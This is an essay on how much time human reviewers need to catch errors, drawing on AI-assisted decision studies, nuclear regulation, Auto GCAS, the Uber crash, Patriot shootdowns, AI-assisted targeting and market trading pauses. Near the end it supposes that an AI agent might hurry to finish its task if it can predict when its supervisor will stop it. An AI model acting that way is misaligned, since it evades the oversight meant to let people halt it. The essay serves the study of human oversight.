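The detection curve D(t) is the share of wrong actions that reviewers have caught by time t. It starts at zero and never falls, because a caught error stays caught. If reviewers have caught 30 of 100 wrong payments after 2 minutes and 45 after 10, then D(2) = 0.30 and D(10) = 0.45. A company that needs to catch 40% of wrong payments can use the curve to find when D(t) reaches 0.40.

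The detection curve may never get close to 100%, unlike the share of reviewers who have answered. Suppose reviewers can recognise only 60% of errors, however long they look, and the time they take to recognise those errors follows the lognormal pattern with a median of 4 minutes and a spread of 0.7. Then D(t) = 0.6 × Φ(ln(t/4)/0.7), with t in minutes. Review catches about 38% of errors in 5 minutes, 54% in 10 and 59% in 20. Waiting another hour adds less than one percentage point. A company that needs to catch 80% has to give reviewers better information or tools, because a longer window won't be enough.

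To measure the curve, researchers can hide known errors among correct cases, randomly assign reviewers to different time limits, and count the errors caught under each limit. Letting reviewers choose their own pace is easier, but the results are harder to interpret. Someone who spends 10 minutes on a case may be a careful reviewer, or may have noticed something odd in the first minute and spent the other nine confirming it. Researchers also have to count the correct actions that reviewers stopped by mistake, because a reviewer who rejects everything in one second catches every error but also stops every correct action.

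Each type of error needs its own curve. A clerk might spot three extra zeros in a payment within seconds but need to make a phone call to identify a forged invoice. If most of the test errors are extra zeros, a combined curve will make a short window look adequate for forgeries too.

### Time pressure and automated advice

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) measured something close to two points on a detection curve. They asked 316 people to solve logic puzzles about choosing medicines for sick aliens. Some participants received recommendations from an AI that gave the best answer 60% of the time, a second-best answer 20% and a wrong one 20%. Half of the conditions included an on-screen timer to encourage participants to finish each puzzle within 60 seconds, though nothing happened if they took longer.

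In the table of results, a flawed recommendation is one that was wrong or only second-best. Accuracy is an average score, with half a point for a second-best answer.

| When participants saw the AI's advice | Timers | Average time | Accuracy | Flawed recommendations followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before deciding | No | 76 s | 0.77 | 41% |
| Before deciding | Yes | 41 s | 0.74 | 59% |
| After a first decision | No | 79 s | 0.79 | 36% |
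| After a first decision | Yes | 55 s | 0.76 | 44% |

Participants who saw the advice first avoided 59% of the flawed recommendations when they took 76 seconds on average, but only 41% when they took 41 seconds. These figures only approximate D(t), because someone who avoids the AI's wrong answer may still not find the right one.

Their overall accuracy, however, fell only from 0.77 to 0.74, because the AI was usually right and people who followed it without much thought still scored well. Accuracy fell much more in the cases where the AI was wrong, which are the cases review is meant to catch. A manager who looked only at overall accuracy might miss this effect of the shorter window.

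The order of the steps also mattered. Under time pressure, people who had to decide for themselves before seeing the advice followed 44% of the flawed recommendations, compared with 59% for those who saw the advice first. The people who decided first also took 14 seconds longer. Without timers, the gap between the two groups was small enough to be due to chance.

Rieger and Manzey (2022) found a related effect in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, in which participants searched X-ray images of luggage with either 4.5 or 9 seconds per image. Some worked alone and others had help from an automated aid. The shorter time made decisions worse for people working alone and for those who got the aid's advice before inspecting the image, but did no measurable harm when the advice came afterwards. People working with the aid still mostly did worse than the aid would have done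 by itself.

Time pressure can make people rely less on a machine's advice. Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) separated the time people have to make a first decision from the time they have to reconsider it after seeing advice. According to Swaroop and colleagues' summary of the results, shortening the first period had no consistent effect on reliance, while shortening the second usually reduced it. People who have no time to weigh the advice may simply keep their own answer. Whoever sets a review window should therefore decide how much of it comes before the advice and how much after, as well as its total length.

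The pattern also appears in medical work, though the evidence is thinner. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports an experiment in which participants estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples with AI help. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its answer, reliance averaged 0.49 without time pressure and 0.55 with it, based on 280 judgments in each condition. The measure combines good advice with bad, so the higher figure does not by itself show that participants made more mistakes. Their confidence barely changed, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5, which suggests that asking reviewers how confident they feel is a poor way to find out whether they had enough time.

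In an earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without timers. People who had worked with the timers stayed fast after the timers disappeared. This may also be why the increase in reliance on flawed advice was too small to be statistically significant in that experiment. If office workers behave the same way, a company may extend a window from 1 minute to 10 and find that its staff still answer in 1. It would have to measure the curve again after the change, preferably once staff had had a few weeks to adjust.

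### When more time does not help

A longer window helps only if people use the extra time on something that could reveal the error. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants who stood to lose money spent 40% longer than others on their first decision and 10% longer considering the AI's advice, yet their accuracy fell. Participants under time pressure also did worse. The experiment shows that people can take longer without deciding better. It does not show that the extra time did harm, because the threat of losing money may have disrupted their thinking in other ways.

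Review times on hard cases are easy to misread, because people can take longer and still judge badly. Swaroop and colleagues cite a study of clinical annotation, the labelling of medical text, in which people spent more time on cases where the AI's recommendation was wrong but were still less accurate on them than on other cases. They may have sensed that something was wrong without being able to tell what. Swaroop and colleagues also cite a study in which giving people more time made them less likely to simply adopt the AI's answer. More time probably helps people who already know enough to correct the AI and need a chance to apply that knowledge.

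The clearest evidence of how reviewers spend their time comes from software development. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people each supervise an AI agent as it wrote code for six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a hidden defect but passed the automatic checks. The researchers had told participants that these checks covered only basic functions. Participants could read the code, run it on their own examples, question the agent and take as long as they liked before submitting the work.

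Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases, or 39%. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. The researchers did not control how long participants spent, and part of the longer average is probably time spent repairing the defect after finding it, so the result doesn't justify giving everyone 11 minutes. An experiment could require the faster participants to keep looking for another 5 minutes. Some might catch the defect, while others might just run the same tests again.

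The second possibility does occur. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the automatic ones. In 23 cases, though, they did only general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work. In one task, the agent's code for calculating a customer's balance ignored refunds. Tests with ordinary or cancelled charges would miss this error, but a test with a charge followed by an equal refund would reveal it immediately, because the balance should be zero.

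In another five cases, participants ran a test that exposed the defect but did not realise what the result meant. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. A detection curve measured on experts would therefore be too optimistic for a team of beginners.

The kind of defect mattered even more. Participants fixed 75% of the defects in the refund task and only 8% in the hardest one. Dissanayake and colleagues had not noticed this difference in their pilot tests, which shows that an average over a few tasks can easily mislead. The 39% figure would change with a different mix of defects.

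Participants could not tell when they had looked long enough. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left the defect in place, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative, but mainly when compared with the same person's ratings on other tasks. When participants felt they had been more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer and were more likely to have caught the defect.

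Detection can improve without a longer window. After three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had done, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second. They did extra checks about as often as before but understood the results better. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with this kind of task, and nobody knows how long it would last. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task with an obvious failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task the agent had done correctly came in between. That comparison is weak because the second group contained only six people, but it suggests that alertness can fade quickly once the agent seems to be working again.

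Real supervisors will often see far more than one correct result between errors. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who have to approve one request after another stop paying close attention. It is a position paper and reports no time measurements, but approval fatigue is a good reason to measure reviewers late in a normal shift, after a long run of sound requests, as well as in a fresh test session where they expect mistakes.

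### Twenty seconds per target

Few published accounts give a review time for decisions that kill people. In April 2024, +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet, published *"Lavender"*, an investigation by Yuval Abraham based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender that, at one stage of the war, had marked as many as 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to the investigation, officers often spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. An internal check of a sample had reportedly found the system wrong about 10% of the time.

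The 20-second figure comes from officers' recollections, and nobody has published a log of review times. Journalists have reported similarly brief reviews elsewhere, including insurance denials that doctors signed off in seconds. If the officers' account is accurate, the speed of the answer is a poor measure of the quality of the review. Twenty seconds may be enough to notice that the system has marked a woman, but it seems too short to establish whether a man belongs to an armed group, which may require comparing several intelligence sources. The detection curve for a mistake about membership would still have been close to zero when the officer approved the strike.

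The Israeli military disputed the account. It denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether a person is one, and described the system in the account as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It also said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the military's own directives. If analysts did this, the 20 seconds were only the last step of a longer review, but the military did not say how long their examinations took.

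## Decide whether a person can act in time

An engineer can find the margin by subtracting the time reviewers need from the time available before the deadline. If the margin is negative, a person can't be the safeguard, however well trained. A small positive margin is harder to judge, because both figures are estimates and a single delay, such as a locked door, can use it up.

Nuclear regulators let a plant's owner count an operator's action as a safeguard only if analysis and timed trials show that the operator has enough time, with some to spare. Otherwise, equipment generally has to perform the action automatically.

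### Thirty minutes without an operator

In 1978 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up the question of whether operators could act in time. According to the NRC's *Item B-17*, plants then relied on operators to respond to certain faults. After a pipe break, for instance, crews at some reactors had to switch the emergency cooling system by hand to recirculate water, and the time they had depended on the size of the break. In 1984 the American Nuclear Society published a standard, *Time Response Design Criteria for Nuclear Safety Related Operator Actions*, for deciding which actions designers may leave to operators and which they must automate. The current edition, *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants should validate and track response times.

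European regulators use a simpler rule. Under German rules, a reactor's automatic systems should protect it for the first 30 minutes after a fault, and WENRA, the association of western European nuclear regulators, uses the same period. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), guidance from Britain's nuclear regulator, ONR, to its inspectors, shows how the rule works on a timeline. The steps below are ONR's, but the times are invented.

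| Minute | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | A fault creates a need for extra cooling |
| 1 | An alarm tells the operators |
| 13 | The operators have diagnosed the fault and are ready to act |
| 31 | Earliest moment at which the safety analysis may assume that they start |
| 39 | They finish the task, which takes 8 minutes |
| 45 | Last moment at which the cooling can start and still make the reactor safe |

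The operators are ready 18 minutes before the start time assumed in the analysis, and if they start at that assumed time, they finish 6 minutes before the deadline. If the deadline were minute 35, the action would fail the test, even though the operators could probably finish by minute 21. The owner would then have to make the cooling start automatically or give ONR a strong case for an exception. If diagnosis took 40 minutes instead of 12, the analysis could not assume a start before minute 41.

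ONR describes the 30 minutes as a design principle rather than a measurement of how long operators need, and says a measured time would vary by fault and plant. The reasoning is that people are most likely to make mistakes just after a fault begins, when many alarms sound at once and nobody yet understands the situation.

Regulators also differ on when the response period starts. ONR counts from the alarm, while WENRA counts from the fault itself. If a leak takes 5 minutes to set off an alarm, operators under WENRA's rule may have only 25 minutes after the alarm before they need to act.

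ONR accepts shorter times for simple tasks. A crane driver who hears an alarm is already at the controls and only has to stop the crane, whatever the fault, so there is little to diagnose. For work elsewhere in the plant, ONR expects the analysis to allow 30 minutes for diagnosis in the control room and then add the time to pass on the instruction, walk to the equipment and operate it.

Under ONR's principle, operators may start a safety system or repair a failed one during the first half hour, but the design should stop them from switching off a system that is responding correctly to a fault. At Three Mile Island, operators misread the fault and cut back the emergency cooling water. Other industries could adopt ONR's principle wherever adding protection by mistake does little harm.

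### What the margin covers

The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) explains how to test an action that operators take outside the control room during a fire, such as closing a valve by hand. It distinguishes a feasible action from a reliable one. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible. The action is reliable only if different crews can complete it in time, repeatedly and in varying conditions.

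The plant's staff first calculate the time available, allowing for a fire that spreads quickly or a detector that responds slowly. Then they time a trial. The clock runs while the crew notices the alarm, finds the right procedure, calls the fire brigade, sends someone out with tools, and confirms that the valve has closed. (The NRC counts the work of closing the valve as part of the time required, while the tank example subtracted it from the time available. The margin is the same either way.)

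A trial without a real fire leaves out many possible delays, and the extra time has to cover them. The NRC's list includes locked doors, stiff valve wheels, faulty radios, smoke, fire hoses in corridors and workers who are on the far side of the plant. Breathing masks slow some people more than others. During a trial at a running plant, the crew may have to pretend to turn a valve they can't safely touch.

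An expert panel convened in 2004 suggested that the time available should be twice the time measured in the trial. A crew that takes 14 minutes in the trial would need 28 minutes available in a fire. The NRC gives this doubling as an illustration and does not require it.

Doubling the time measured in a trial can still leave some crews too little time. If the trial gives the median time and crews vary as in the lognormal example, with a spread of 0.7, about 16% of crews would need more than double that time. With a spread of 0.4, about 4% would. The NRC accepts a demonstration by one established crew, but one crew's time isn't enough to estimate the spread. Timing several crews would show whether a factor of 2 is enough.

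If the trial takes too long, the staff can store tools beside the valve, choose a shorter route or send more people. The NRC also lets them argue that their calculation of the time available was too cautious. That can be legitimate, but an inspector should check that the staff don't count the same caution twice, once to explain away a failed trial and again as the time margin.

Some critics reject this approach for fires. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an American anti-nuclear group, opposed a rule change that would have let plants rely on operators instead of physical fire protection. A fire-resistant wall works even if nobody notices the fire, so the objection is persuasive where an owner can still build one. The NRC later dropped the rule change because it would not have reduced exemption requests much, but kept the criteria for judging them. By then many plants were using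 manual actions that the NRC had not approved.

### Comparing a person with a machine

Response time alone does not determine whether a person or a machine would do better. *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) proposes choosing whichever has the better expected result, given how often each misses a real event, how often each responds to a false alarm, how serious those errors are and how common real events are.

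A simplified version starts when an alarm sounds. Suppose a missed event costs 100 and a needless action costs 10. The person misses 30% of real events, because they respond too late or judge wrongly, and acts on 10% of false alarms. The machine acts on every alarm and always prevents the harm. If p is the share of alarms that are real, the expected costs per alarm are:

Machine: (1 − p) × 10

Person: p × 0.3 × 100 + (1 − p) × 0.1 × 10

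| Share of alarms that are real | Machine | Person | Ignoring every alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 27.1 | 90 |
| 23% | 7.7 | 7.7 | 23 |
| 5% | 9.5 | 2.45 | 5 |

When 90% of alarms are real, the machine is a much better choice than the person, because the person's misses do much more harm than the machine's few needless actions. When only 5% are real, the person is the better choice, even though they respond no faster than before. Letting the machine act is then worse than disconnecting the alarm, because 19 of its 20 actions are needless.

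The break-even point is where about 23% of alarms are real, and it depends on the length of the window. If a longer window cut the person's misses from 30% to 5%, the machine would be the better choice only when more than 64% of alarms were real. If the window were so short that the person always came too late, the break-even point would fall to about 8%. Speed therefore matters, but an engineer who knows only the response times can't tell whether a system is above or below the break-even point.

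Even a good detector often produces mostly false alarms when the event is rare. Suppose a detector catches 99% of dangerous cases and gives false alarms in 1% of harmless ones. If one case in 1,000 is dangerous, then 100,000 cases produce 99 real alarms and 999 false ones, so only 9% of the alarms are real. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the "cry-wolf effect", in which frequent false alarms lead operators to ignore automated advice. The person's miss rate would then be higher than 30%, so an engineer should measure it with the alarms that people will actually get.

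Expected cost can also be low even when a rare disaster is possible, because many small savings can offset the disaster in the average. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss other criteria partly for this reason. A regulator who can't accept even one meltdown would want a limit on the worst case as well as a low expected cost.

### Automation that waits

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) gives the pilot of a fighter aircraft nearly all of the available time to act before it intervenes. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares that path with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes control, rolls the aircraft upright, pulls it into a climb and returns control to the pilot.

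Earlier systems only warned the pilot. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) explains that this was not enough because the warnings were prone to false alarms, and a pilot might misread one, respond with the wrong manoeuvre or be unable to respond at all. Hard turns can drain blood from a pilot's brain and cause a blackout. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) cites research that puts the total period of incapacitation at 28 seconds.

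*Point of Recovery*, Shapiro's article in the Air Force's magazine, describes a student who passed out during such a turn in an F-16. The aircraft fell from more than 3 miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor repeatedly radioed "Two recover." With less than four seconds left, the system pulled the aircraft up. If the student needed anything close to 28 seconds to recover, no warning could have saved him.

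The designers required the system first to do no harm, second to stay out of the pilot's way, and third to prevent collisions. They ranked avoiding interference above preventing collisions because fighter pilots fly close to the ground on purpose and can switch the system off if it annoys them. To find out how long the system should wait before acting, test pilots flew towards the ground, pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable, and rated their anxiety.

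Lyons and colleagues define the nuisance budget as the time between when pilots would no longer object to an automatic recovery and when it would be too late to prevent a crash. For example, if pilots would stop objecting 6.5 seconds before the aircraft hits the ground, and the hardest possible pull-up must start at least 5 seconds before, the nuisance budget is 1.5 seconds.

Waiting also makes the alarm more accurate. Most pilots who can see the danger will have pulled up by then, so those who haven't are much more likely to need help. This raises p in the expected-cost comparison towards 100% without a better sensor, and the pilot keeps almost all of the available time.

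The system made 1,670 automatic recoveries in development tests without a failure, according to Shapiro. *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* counts 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both organisations helped build the system, and some of those pilots might not have crashed without it. A pilot quoted by Fighter Sweep, a military aviation site, recalled three needless recoveries in 1,000 hours of flying by his unit. He also recalled early complaints from pilots who were diving to fire at ground targets.

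The method works because the ground doesn't move and engineers know how sharply an F-16 can climb, so the system can calculate the latest moment it can act and still prevent a crash. The manoeuvre also does little harm if the pilot didn't need it. Few bank payments or medical decisions meet all of these conditions. Even for aircraft, Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much might fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool, which would cancel out the safety it adds.

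### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's investigation, the car's designers had made it wait before it acted, and that wait used up the time to prevent the crash.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car detects Herzberg but does not identify her as a pedestrian |
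| 1.2 | It recognises that a collision is imminent and holds back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The hold ends, a warning sounds and the car begins to plan a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | The driver takes the steering wheel |

Uber had added the one-second delay because false alarms could make the car brake hard. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over. But the software gave no warning when the delay began, so a driver who had not seen the danger had no reason to act. The warning came 0.2 seconds before impact, while drivers in the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined took an average of 2.72 seconds to take over.

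After the delay, the software was designed to brake as hard as it could only if that would avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded the warning and slowed the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to reduce a 40 mph impact to 20 mph. Hard braking at 7 metres per second squared takes about 16 mph off a car's speed in one second, so braking hard during the delay could have made the impact much less severe, though nobody can say whether Herzberg would have survived.

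Auto GCAS and Uber's software both waited to avoid needless actions. Auto GCAS stops waiting while a recovery is still possible. Uber's delay lasted one second however much time was left, and in this case it began when the car could probably no longer stop in time. A fixed delay is safe only if the remaining time is always longer than the delay plus the time the machine needs to act.

The driver was looking at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency, the tendency to lose attention when watching a machine that usually works. If the system had warned her 5.6 seconds before impact, a driver with the average response time would have had almost 3 seconds left to brake, roughly the time the car needed to stop. But the software had not yet identified the object,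 and if it had warned the driver about every unidentified object, she might have learned to ignore the warnings.

The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever its own software was driving, partly because the two systems could interfere with each other. The only backup was a distracted person who had too little time to act.

### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot missile systems used in Iraq in 2003 could act in time but could not distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy targets reliably enough. Their missiles killed both crew members of a British Tornado and the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18.

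The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the Patriot's software had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The software's criteria for such a missile were broad, and the descending Tornado met them. The battery's crew checked for the radio signal that identifies friendly aircraft and received none, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The crew also lacked some of its communications equipment, so other units could do little to help it identify the target.

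The inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide, four times the 15 seconds that Cummings and colleagues give for rejecting a launch in automatic mode. It also concluded that if the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. The crew had been trained to react quickly and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms, so a longer window alone would have helped only crews that already knew what to look for.

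Waiting was dangerous here too, because a real anti-radiation missile could have killed the crew. But the alarms were probably less reliable than the crews assumed. In a 2005 report, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over Iraq, while Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. With so many friendly aircraft in view of the radars, even a very small error rate was likely to get some of them shot down. The board wanted operators to have more control.

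The expected-cost comparison leads to the same advice. Shooting down a friendly aircraft is about as bad as failing to stop an attack, so suppose a needless action counts as 100 instead of 10. With the same error rates for the person and the machine, the machine has the lower expected cost only when more than 75% of alarms are real, compared with 23% before. Automatic fire may be right during a heavy missile attack, when nearly every alarm is real, and wrong the next day, when many friendly aircraft are flying. The crew should change the mode when the mix of targets changes.

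### Speed and human control of weapons

People disagree about whether armed forces should keep a person in such decisions at all. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, argues that a side that waits for a person to decide can lose to one that lets machines decide, because the mach5ine-run side can act many times before the other acts once. The article's main evidence comes from computer security, where, according to an industry tracker called the Zero Day Clock, the average time from the publication of a software flaw to its first use in an attack fell below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026.

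The argument holds when the human step takes up most of the response time. If a ship's radar detects a missile 20 seconds away and its guns need 10 seconds to stop it, a person who needs 15 seconds to decide will be too late. The argument is weaker when other steps, such as installing a security fix, take longer than the human one. In an air strike that takes six hours to plan and fly, removing a five-minute review saves little more than 1% of the time. The article limits the argument to decisions in which the difference in speed between attacker and defender determines the outcome, and recommends that people keep making most other decisions.

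It also argues that the machine saves little if reviewers repeat its work, and that reviewers add little protection if they don't. This is a good objection to a review that lasts seconds, but checking can be much quicker than redoing the work, as with the refund test in the software experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. A reviewer of targets might likewise check one decisive fact, such as whether a building's use has changed since the last photograph, though it is difficult to know which fact to check.

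Opponents of fast autonomous weapons argue instead that if nobody can judge an attack before it happens, the attack should not happen. ICRAC rejects short veto windows on these grounds. Applied to every weapon, this principle would also bar a ship from defending its crew against the missile 20 seconds away, even in open sea with no civilians nearby. The argument is much stronger for attacks on people, because a machine can't easily tell whether someone is a fighter, a civilian or a person trying to surrender, and a wrong decision can't be reversed.

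The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which is separate from ICRAC, made a more selective proposal in 2021. It called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects users can't adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it would limit the kinds of target and the area, duration and scale of use, allow use only where no civilians are present, and require that people can supervise the weapons and intervene in time. A ship's missile defence might meet these conditions, but timely intervention is hard when an attack lasts seconds, unless people can act before the first shot, for example by switching the weapon off when an airliner enters the area.

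The US military relies more heavily on such advance limits. Defense Department Directive 3000.09, as revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons, except for some defences against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided that operators supervise them. The directive also calls for realistic testing and for weapons that stay within the time and area their commanders intended.

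Setting limits in advance gives people days or months to think, but the limits cover only what those people foresaw. The Patriot's classification criteria were such limits, written by people who were not under attack, and the Tornado still met them. Limits protect people only if someone tests them against the friendly aircraft, faulty equipment and crowded skies of a real war, and can change them when conditions change. Broad limits also protect less than they seem to. Few unforeseen situations can arise when a system is permitted only to intercept incoming missiles near a ship for an hour, but permission to attack any vehicle in a province for a month leaves most of the judgment to the system.

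The 2026 war between the United States and Iran extended the dispute to attacks planned with AI. An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence publication, reports that the US military's Maven Smart System, built by Palantir and running Anthropic's model Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets. By the essay's calculation, the widely cited figure of 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leaves about 86 seconds for each decision.

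That calculation assumes that one person decides on every strike, one after another, day and night. If 50 teams worked in parallel, each would have about 72 minutes per strike, and analysts may have examined some targets weeks earlier. The figure therefore reflects the tempo of the campaign more than the length of any review. As with the 20-second report from Gaza, we could determine how much time people had only from a record of when each review began and ended.

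The deadline in such a campaign also differs from a Patriot crew's because commanders choose how many fixed targets to strike in a day. If the review time is too short, they can add reviewers or strike fewer targets. An enemy can impose a short deadline when a target is about to move or a missile launcher is about to fire, but those cases don't justify a short review of a building that will still be there tomorrow. A slow opening can give the enemy time to hide or strike back, but commanders should estimate that risk of waiting for the targets concerned rather than assume it for all 1,000.

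The essay argues that Western armies can't keep their present form of oversight at this speed, and that they should decide now which judgments humans must still make. In its main example, a commander responsible for many deaths is about to leave a building near an important cultural site. Striking him may be lawful, but he is in contact with people exploring a ceasefire. Whether to strike depends on how much the talks are worth, which no sensor can measure. A government could settle part of that in advance, for instance by requiring a minister's approval to strike anyone involved in negotiations, but the rule would work only if the officers choosing targets knew about the talks.

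The essay also suggests using a second AI system to challenge the proposed targets while people review them. This could help if the second system has different information or looks for specific errors, such as an outdated photograph. But its objections take time to read, and if both systems rely on the same faulty intelligence, they may make the same mistake about a target. An army could test this by comparing reviewers' detection curves with and without the second system, over the time they would have in war.

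## Gain time before harm is done

When the margin is too small, an engineer can sometimes change the process so that the harm comes later or starts smaller. Suppose the alarm on the chemical tank also halves the flow of liquid into it. The tank then overflows 20 minutes after the alarm instead of 10. The operator has 19 minutes instead of 9, and the margin grows from 2 minutes to 12. But the plant loses some production every time the alarm is false. Decision theorists can calculate the value of the extra time, which is zero if the reviewer couldn't learn anything that would change the decision.

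### Pausing a market

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and then recovered most of the loss within an hour. Much of the early selling was in the E-Mini, a futures contract whose price follows the shares of 500 large American companies. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of two US market regulators, the CFTC and SEC, one fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts, worth $1.9 billion, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Sellers who wanted to reduce their holdings, rather than trade in and out within minutes, together sold about 30,000 more contracts than were bought by buyers who wanted to increase theirs.

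At 2:45:28 the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers stopped trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. The regulators' staff, quoted in Mother Jones (2010), wrote that selling pressure eased and buying interest grew during the pause, and that prices stabilised when trading resumed.

Traders could still enter, change and cancel orders during those five seconds, but the exchange did not carry out any trades. According to IFM (2011), an educational institute for the futures industry, such a pause is meant to prevent a chain of stop-loss orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. Each sale can push the price down to the level that triggers the next, much as each power station that disconnected in Spain raised the voltage for the others. The pause gave buyers time to arrive before the chain continued.

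A five-second pause is too short for a person to study a market, so trading programs probably drove much of the recovery. According to the regulators' summary, reposted on the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010), pauses give people time to reassess and algorithms time to reset. The fund's program kept selling until 2:51 while the price rose, according to *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, an article in the futures trade publication FOW. The market could therefore recover without anyone finding the program and switching it off.

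One recovery is weak evidence that the pause caused it. The exchange's computers pause trading when the price is falling fast, and prices sometimes rebound from such a point anyway. CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the rally, but it has an obvious interest in saying so. Its better argument is that futures and shares had fallen almost in step until the pause, after which futures stopped falling while shares, which had no such pause, continued to fall steeply. However, buyers were also disappearing from individual shares at that moment, so the pause was not the only difference between the two markets.

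The comparison also shows that a pause in one market doesn't necessarily stabilize others. While the futures recovered, some shares traded for as little as a penny. Euromoney's *FX comment* quotes the SEC's chair as saying that differing rules across exchanges had made the disruption worse. One early hypothesis was that when one exchange slowed its trading, orders went to others with fewer buyers.

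### Fifteen seconds, then five minutes

After the crash, US exchanges began to pause trading in individual shares across all American markets at once. In April 2011 they asked the SEC to approve a replacement called limit up-limit down, which is still in force. It bans trades outside a price band set around each share's average price over the previous five minutes. *Guardrails for Market Volatility*, a guide from the brokers' regulator FINRA, explains that the width of the band depends on the share. If the average is $25 and the band is 5%, the share can trade between $23.75 and $26.25.

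Suppose the price falls until the cheapest shares on offer cost exactly $23.75. The share then enters what the LULD Plan website calls a limit state. If buyers take all the shares offered at that price, or the sellers withdraw them, within 15 seconds, trading continues as normal. Otherwise, the share's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes and can extend the pause by another five.

The 15 seconds help distinguish a mistyped order, which other traders quickly absorb, from a real shortage of buyers. Auto GCAS similarly delays acting in case the pilot pulls up. The next five minutes give a person time to read the news, phone a client or discover that their own program is the one selling.

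Because the band moves with the average, the rule catches fast falls and misses slow ones. A share that loses 1% a minute is about 2.5% below its five-minute average, so it would stay inside a 5% band while losing about 45% of its value in an hour. That is reasonable in a market, where people can react to a slow fall without help. A company that used the same method for an AI agent's spending would also need a limit on total spending.

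A pause can also deprive other people of information. On 24 August 2015, safeguards against a crash kept nearly half of the securities held by exchange-traded funds from starting to trade when the New York Stock Exchange opened. (These funds hold a basket of shares and trade like a share themselves.) Without current prices for the basket, traders could not tell what a fund was worth. This uncertainty helped to cause more pauses. According to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*, the funds' prices dropped so quickly that they set off 1,278 trading halts, and 19% of the funds fell by 20% or more.

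People may also sell sooner because they expect a pause. Someone who fears being unable to sell at 5% down has a reason to sell at 4%, which pushes the price towards the limit. Economists call this the magnet effect, and China's experience in January 2016 fits it. A new rule stopped share trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall in the main index and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On two of the rule's first four days, the index reached the first limit and then, within minutes of trading resuming, the second. Regulators then suspended the rule. Prices might have fallen as far without it, but the second limit was so close to the first that anyone who wanted to sell that day had good reason to hurry.

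Pauses therefore seem most useful when the cause is temporary, such as a runaway program or a brief shortage of buyers. They are less likely to help when people have real bad news or when the pause could trap them. An agent's supervisor has an easier task than an exchange in one respect, because ordinary software has no reason to hurry before a pause. But an AI agent might have a reason to hurry if it can predict when its supervisor will stop it and stopping would keep it from finishing its task.

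### Releasing to a few machines first

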